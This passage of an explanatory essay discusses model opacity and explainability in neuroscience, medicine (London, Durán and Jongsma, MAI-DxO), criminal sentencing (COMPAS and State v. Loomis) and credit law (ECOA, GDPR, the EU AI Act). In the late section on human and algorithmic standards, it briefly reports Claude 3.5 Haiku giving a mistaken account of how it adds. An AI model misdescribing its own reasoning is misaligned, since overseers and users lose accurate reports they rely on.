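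A recurrent network from 2012 decodes movements more accurately but offers no such picture. Chirimuuta argues that it would still be hard to understand even with its equations written out, because they would be nonlinear and have many more terms.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that accurate models are often harder to understand, but deny that scientists who use them must therefore understand the brain less well. On their account, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to change it. A complicated model might help with all three even if nobody fully understands it.

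They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists, Bob and Alice, who study behaviour that depends on five factors. Suppose the factors have the values 1, 1, 5, 2 and 1, and the behaviour is

0.8 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.7

Bob's model adds up the first two factors. He understands it perfectly, but it predicts 2. Alice's model includes all five factors, but she always forgets the last one and predicts 5.6. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she predicts the behaviour much better.

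But Alice's model has a separate term for each factor in the real system, whereas scientists who train a network do not usually know which of its parts, if any, correspond to something in the brain. Without that knowledge, Alice would have an accurate number but could say little about why the behaviour occurs.

Crook and Kästner therefore expect scientists to combine what they learn from a network with experiments and other models. In one of their examples, Leo Kozachkov and colleagues studied working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, by training recurrent networks to remember items during a delay. Some networks had connections whose strength could change briefly as the network ran, as connections in the brain can, while others did not. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections withstood damage better, and their activity was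 more like activity recorded in the primate prefrontal cortex.

The researchers could learn from this comparison without reading the trained weights, because they had chosen how the networks differed. The result supports the hypothesis that brief changes in connections help working memory in the brain, but does not establish it, since another mechanism might produce similar activity and resistance to damage.

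A statistical match between a network layer and a brain area, like the one mentioned earlier between the early layers of image networks and early visual areas, may not mean that the two do the same job. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* describes a study in which Sexton and Love translated brain activity into activity in a network's layers and tested how well the network could then classify objects. Even activity from early visual areas supported classification only when they translated it into a late layer.

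Scientists can also look inside an image network for ideas about the brain. Crook and Kästner point to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Their circuit involves more than 50,000 weights, but researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences and rebuild it by hand. This weakens Chirimuuta's argument as it applies to that part of the network, because the algorithm is much simpler than the number of weights would suggest.

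Konstantin Willeke and colleagues then found groups of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, that prefer complex features such as curves, grids and eye-like shapes. Many of these preferences strikingly resemble those of units in InceptionV1. The researchers proposed using the network to predict how groups of V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, and testing the predictions in monkeys. Scientists could learn something new about V4 this way even if they did not understand most of InceptionV1.

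## Who is owed an explanation when a model decides about people?

Scientists can test an idea from an opaque network before they rely on it, but a model's output may affect patients, borrowers and defendants immediately. The explanation they need depends on the decision. A patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, while someone denied a loan or a shorter sentence may need to show that the decision was wrong.

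### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, a belief that clinical trials eventually disproved.

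London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, careful testing matters more than explanation. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease.

London proposes that regulators approve each model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition, instead of letting hospitals use any model with a good score. Developers would test the model on data from several places and compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

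London also argues that the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. This is a fair account, but the researchers noticed the pattern only because one of their models was readable.

The comparison with drugs has a limit too. A randomised trial compares patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, so it can show that the drug helped even if nobody knows how. A test on old medical records measures how often a model is right, but does not show that patients do better when doctors use the model. A model with only a good test score therefore has weaker support than aspirin, and needs the kind of trial that London recommends.

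### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop *computational reliabilism*, a theory of when doctors may trust a model they cannot inspect. Under this theory, doctors are justified in believing a model's output if the model is a reliable process, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, staff can trust the dose it gives for the next patient without following the calculation.

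The theory relies on four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

- *Verification and validation* compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model.
- *A history of use* shows where similar programs have succeeded and failed.
- *Expert knowledge* lets specialists judge whether the program and its results make sense.

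Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could justify trust in a model instead. If a second program explains the first, they argue, users need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to heat maps and similar additions, but it is weaker against a readable model, such as a list of three rules, because nobody needs a second program to read it. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as a fifth sign of reliability.

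A harder problem for reliabilism is that a model can be reliable for most patients and unreliable for some. Suppose it is right for 96% of 950 patients with common forms of a disease, and for 70% of 50 patients with a rare form. Its overall accuracy is then about 95%, but a doctor treating someone with the rare form should trust it much less. Testing the two groups separately would reveal the difference, but only if somebody thought to divide the patients that way.

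A correct output does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Two cautious doctors could accept this prediction and still act differently. One might give antibiotics at once, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. No explanation of the algorithm would resolve their disagreement. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling, but still see reasons for fear because being justified in believing an output does not mean being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma treat reliability as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

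Some critics worry that nobody would be responsible for an opaque model's mistakes. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which most of them could not fully explain. The comparison works if doctors know when the machine tends to fail. Radiologists know, for instance, that a patient's movement blurs a scan, but few doctors could say what makes a particular network fail.

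### Explanations for a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. A heat map of a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to a cloudy patch that suggests pneumonia, to the outline of the heart, or to a texture left by the X-ray machine. A doctor is likely to assume it was the cloudy patch, because that is what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

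HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic and colleagues call the doctor's mistake "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a black box better from reading an explanation made up for it after the fact.

A case from radiology supports both sides. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a program that identified only the hospital system an X-ray came from would have had an AUC of about 0.86. A network trained on images from both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those systems, but about 0.82 on images from a third.

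The test on the third system exposed the weakness without any explanation, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect. But developers who know only that accuracy fell have to guess why. Zech and colleagues had to investigate what networks could detect in the images, and found that a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly. Developers who know this can remove clues such as the markers that technicians place on X-rays, or balance the training data.

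Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods on similar grounds in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept many of the criticisms, but think the methods can help prevent people from losing control over AI systems, a danger that clinical testing alone cannot remove. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new cases, or when doctors work less well with the model because of it.

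The second aim can make a less accurate model the better choice. Suppose an opaque model is right for 90% of patients and a readable one for 87%. If doctors cannot tell when the opaque model is wrong and always follow it, they are right 90% of the time. If they correct a third of the readable model's mistakes and never overrule its correct answers, they are right about 91% of the time. But if they also wrongly overrule it on two patients in every hundred, they are right only about 89% of the time. Only a trial with doctors using both models would show which is better, so London's advice to test applies to readable models as well.

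### What patients need to know

Explanations may also matter for consent. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, suppose that AI systems become more accurate than doctors. Doctors would then have a professional duty to follow them, but could not tell patients how the systems had reached their conclusions. They think this conflicts with the ideal that patients take part in decisions about their care and understand the reasons for them.

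Durán and Jongsma think the real threat to patients' autonomy is lack of choice. A program that ranks treatments only by how long patients survive may not suit a patient who most wants to avoid suffering, and explaining how the program computed its ranking would not help that patient. They recommend that such programs present several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that patient and doctor can discuss them.

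This is convincing for treatment choices, where patients want to know about consequences, but less so when a patient doubts the diagnosis and wants to know whether the system took an old injury into account. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, conclude that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Even an accurate engineer's explanation of a network may not answer a patient's questions.

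### The cost of refusing an opaque system

If an opaque system is much more accurate than the available alternative, refusing to use it harms people's health. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses AI models to diagnose patients step by step. It simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The system chooses what to ask about a patient's history and which tests to order, and it revises its hypotheses after each result.

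The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 83%, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system's accuracy was 80% and the physicians' was 47%. If these differences held in practice, the system would correctly diagnose 47 more of every hundred very difficult cases and 33 more of every hundred emergency cases.

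These results may not hold. The cases were simulations, and the study did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The choice of physicians also widened the gap. TechCrunch objected that the study tested internists and general practitioners, although specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, according to 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

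Other evidence suggests that the advantage also holds outside simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on an earlier study in which a model outperformed doctors on real emergency cases, although it worked from text alone and doctors also have to use images, sounds and a patient's behaviour. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that language models named the final diagnosis accurately but were worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms, which a doctor needs to check a model's answer.

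None of these results compares an opaque system with an equally well-developed readable one, so they show what would be lost by doing without such systems, rather than by requiring transparency. A hospital also has more choices than obeying the system or banning it. MAI-DxO's questions and test orders are visible, and a doctor can often confirm a suggested diagnosis with a biopsy or blood test without knowing how the system arrived at it. But a doctor can't check a prediction that a patient will die within a month until it is too late to act on it, and so has to depend much more on the system's past reliability.

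### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

In court, a model's output may affect a person's freedom, and no later test can show that the decision was correct. The commercial program COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a long questionnaire to rate, from 1 to 10, the risk that the defendant will commit another crime.

In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on three measures. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

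Loomis appealed, arguing that the judge's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. The company that made the program treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. He also argued that a score based on what other people had done denied him an individual sentence, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016, reasoning that he could check his criminal record and his answers to the questionnaire, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its formula and concerns that it may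 rate members of minorities as high risk too often. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Durán and Jongsma cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, people's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. Loomis faced secrecy, and the company could have removed much of the opacity by publishing the formula.

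There is also little sign that the secret formula made COMPAS more accurate than a simple public one. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions with what had happened to about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether they would be arrested again within two years in about 65% of cases. A linear formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right in about 67%. Rudin's list of three rules, mentioned earlier, predicts a new arrest if the defendant is

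1. a man aged 18 to 20,
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
3. someone with more than three previous offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest.

A defendant judged by this list could argue that the court counted someone else's offence, that the cut-off at age 20 is arbitrary, or that nobody should receive a longer sentence for being young. With COMPAS, even a simple mistake is hard to dispute. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation, found an error on his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the error had affected his score.

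Outsiders can still learn much about a secret model from its outputs. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County. Among people who were not arrested again, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both findings can be correct when the groups have different arrest rates, and publishing the formula would not settle which kind of fairness matters more. But it would help individuals such as Rodríguez, because averages over thousands of cases don't reveal the errors in a single case.

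### The reasons American lenders must give

American law has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The same duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, stated that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

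The commentary describes two ways to find the main reasons for a denial by a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The table shows an invented applicant who scored 195 points, below the 230 needed to pass.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
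|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of credit in use | 30 | 65 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 10 |
| Income | 60 | 40 | none | 50 | none |

The most important reason is the share of available credit in use under the first method and payment history under the second. Both correctly describe the same scorecard, so even a fully readable model does not determine a single explanation. A network has no separate points to compare, and lenders often choose the reasons using attribution methods such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the choice of baseline.

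The required reasons explain the model rather than the applicant's chances of repaying. In the commentary's example, a lender scores the age of an applicant's car. If this was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. Someone who learns that "length of residence" was a reason can check whether the lender had the right address history, but may not learn how many more years would have been enough.

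### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

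Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions such a right only in its preamble, which is not binding. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

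The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can give even if its model is a neural network.

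The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret, but the Court did not accept that secrecy automatically justified refusing an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Loomis had no comparable procedure for testing the company's claim.

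An explanation of what was *actually applied* has to be faithful. A lender does not meet the Court's standard by sending an applicant a clear, plausible attribution that does not match the network's behaviour. Applicants would struggle to detect the mismatch because they cannot run the network, but an authority with access to it could test the explanation.

Article 22 has an important gap, because it covers only decisions that are solely automated. In 2023, the Court narrowed the gap by ruling that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The law is less clear about scores that a human considers alongside much other evidence, as the judge in *Loomis* did.

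### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The systems must come with instructions that describe their accuracy and limits and, where relevant, how to explain their output. These duties help borrowers and patients only indirectly, because the information goes to the bank or hospital.

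Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for an explanation if it used the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

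Many of these duties do not yet apply. According to National Law Review (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections include Article 13 but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices.

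| Duty under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Make stand-alone high-risk systems interpretable for those who use them (Article 13) | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (Article 13) | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
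| Explain individual decisions to the people affected (Article 86) | Outside the postponement, but practical effect uncertain |

Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain. A borrower could reply that Article 86 is already in force and that the Act lists the systems the article covers. Until a court decides, the GDPR gives borrowers a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

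The duties under Article 50 concern disclosure (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, 2026). A bank customer may learn that the adviser in a chat window is a machine, but not why it gave a particular answer. Before the amendment took effect, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time for the high-risk rules.

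### Do people have to meet the same standard?

Rules written specially for AI raise a question of fairness. In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics often demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. A judge who refuses bail might explain that the defendant has missed two court dates. Nobody expects the judge to describe what happened in their brain, and the judge could not do so. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should normally explain a decision in the same way, by giving reasons for it without describing the machinery that produced it.

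People, like Claude 3.5 Haiku when it described how it adds, can give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The researchers then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

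Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is sometimes justified. They identify two kinds of situation where algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discuss what this would mean for automated transport. Ordinary reasons can be insufficient when a self-driving car makes a mistake. Suppose the car drives past a stop sign and the manufacturer explains that it "believed" the sign was an advertisement. This may be a reasonable summary, and it might be enough from a human driver, because other people know roughly when drivers misread signs. But a network might have made the mistake because of a few stickers that no driver would have noticed. To prevent another accident, engineers need to know what in the network's design or training made it sensitive to the stickers, and every car with the same software may have the same fault.

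The number of people affected also matters in lending and justice. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants that officer meets, while a widely used model can lead many banks to reject the same kind of applicant. An investigator can also change an applicant's sex or postcode, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes, but cannot make a judge decide the same case again with no memory of the first decision. It is therefore often reasonable to hold models to a higher standard simply because they are easier to test in this way.

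Zerilli and colleagues are right that people usually shouldn't demand a full account of a model's workings on behalf of the person affected. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view when it rejected complex formulas as explanations, and American lenders must give applicants the same reasons whether a person or a model decides. But the double standard in *Loomis* ran the other way, with less explanation required for a model's assessment than for a person's. If a probation officer had told the court that Loomis was dangerous, Loomis's lawyer could have asked which facts the officer had relied on and how much each had mattered. The company behind COMPAS did not have to disclose how much each fact mattered.
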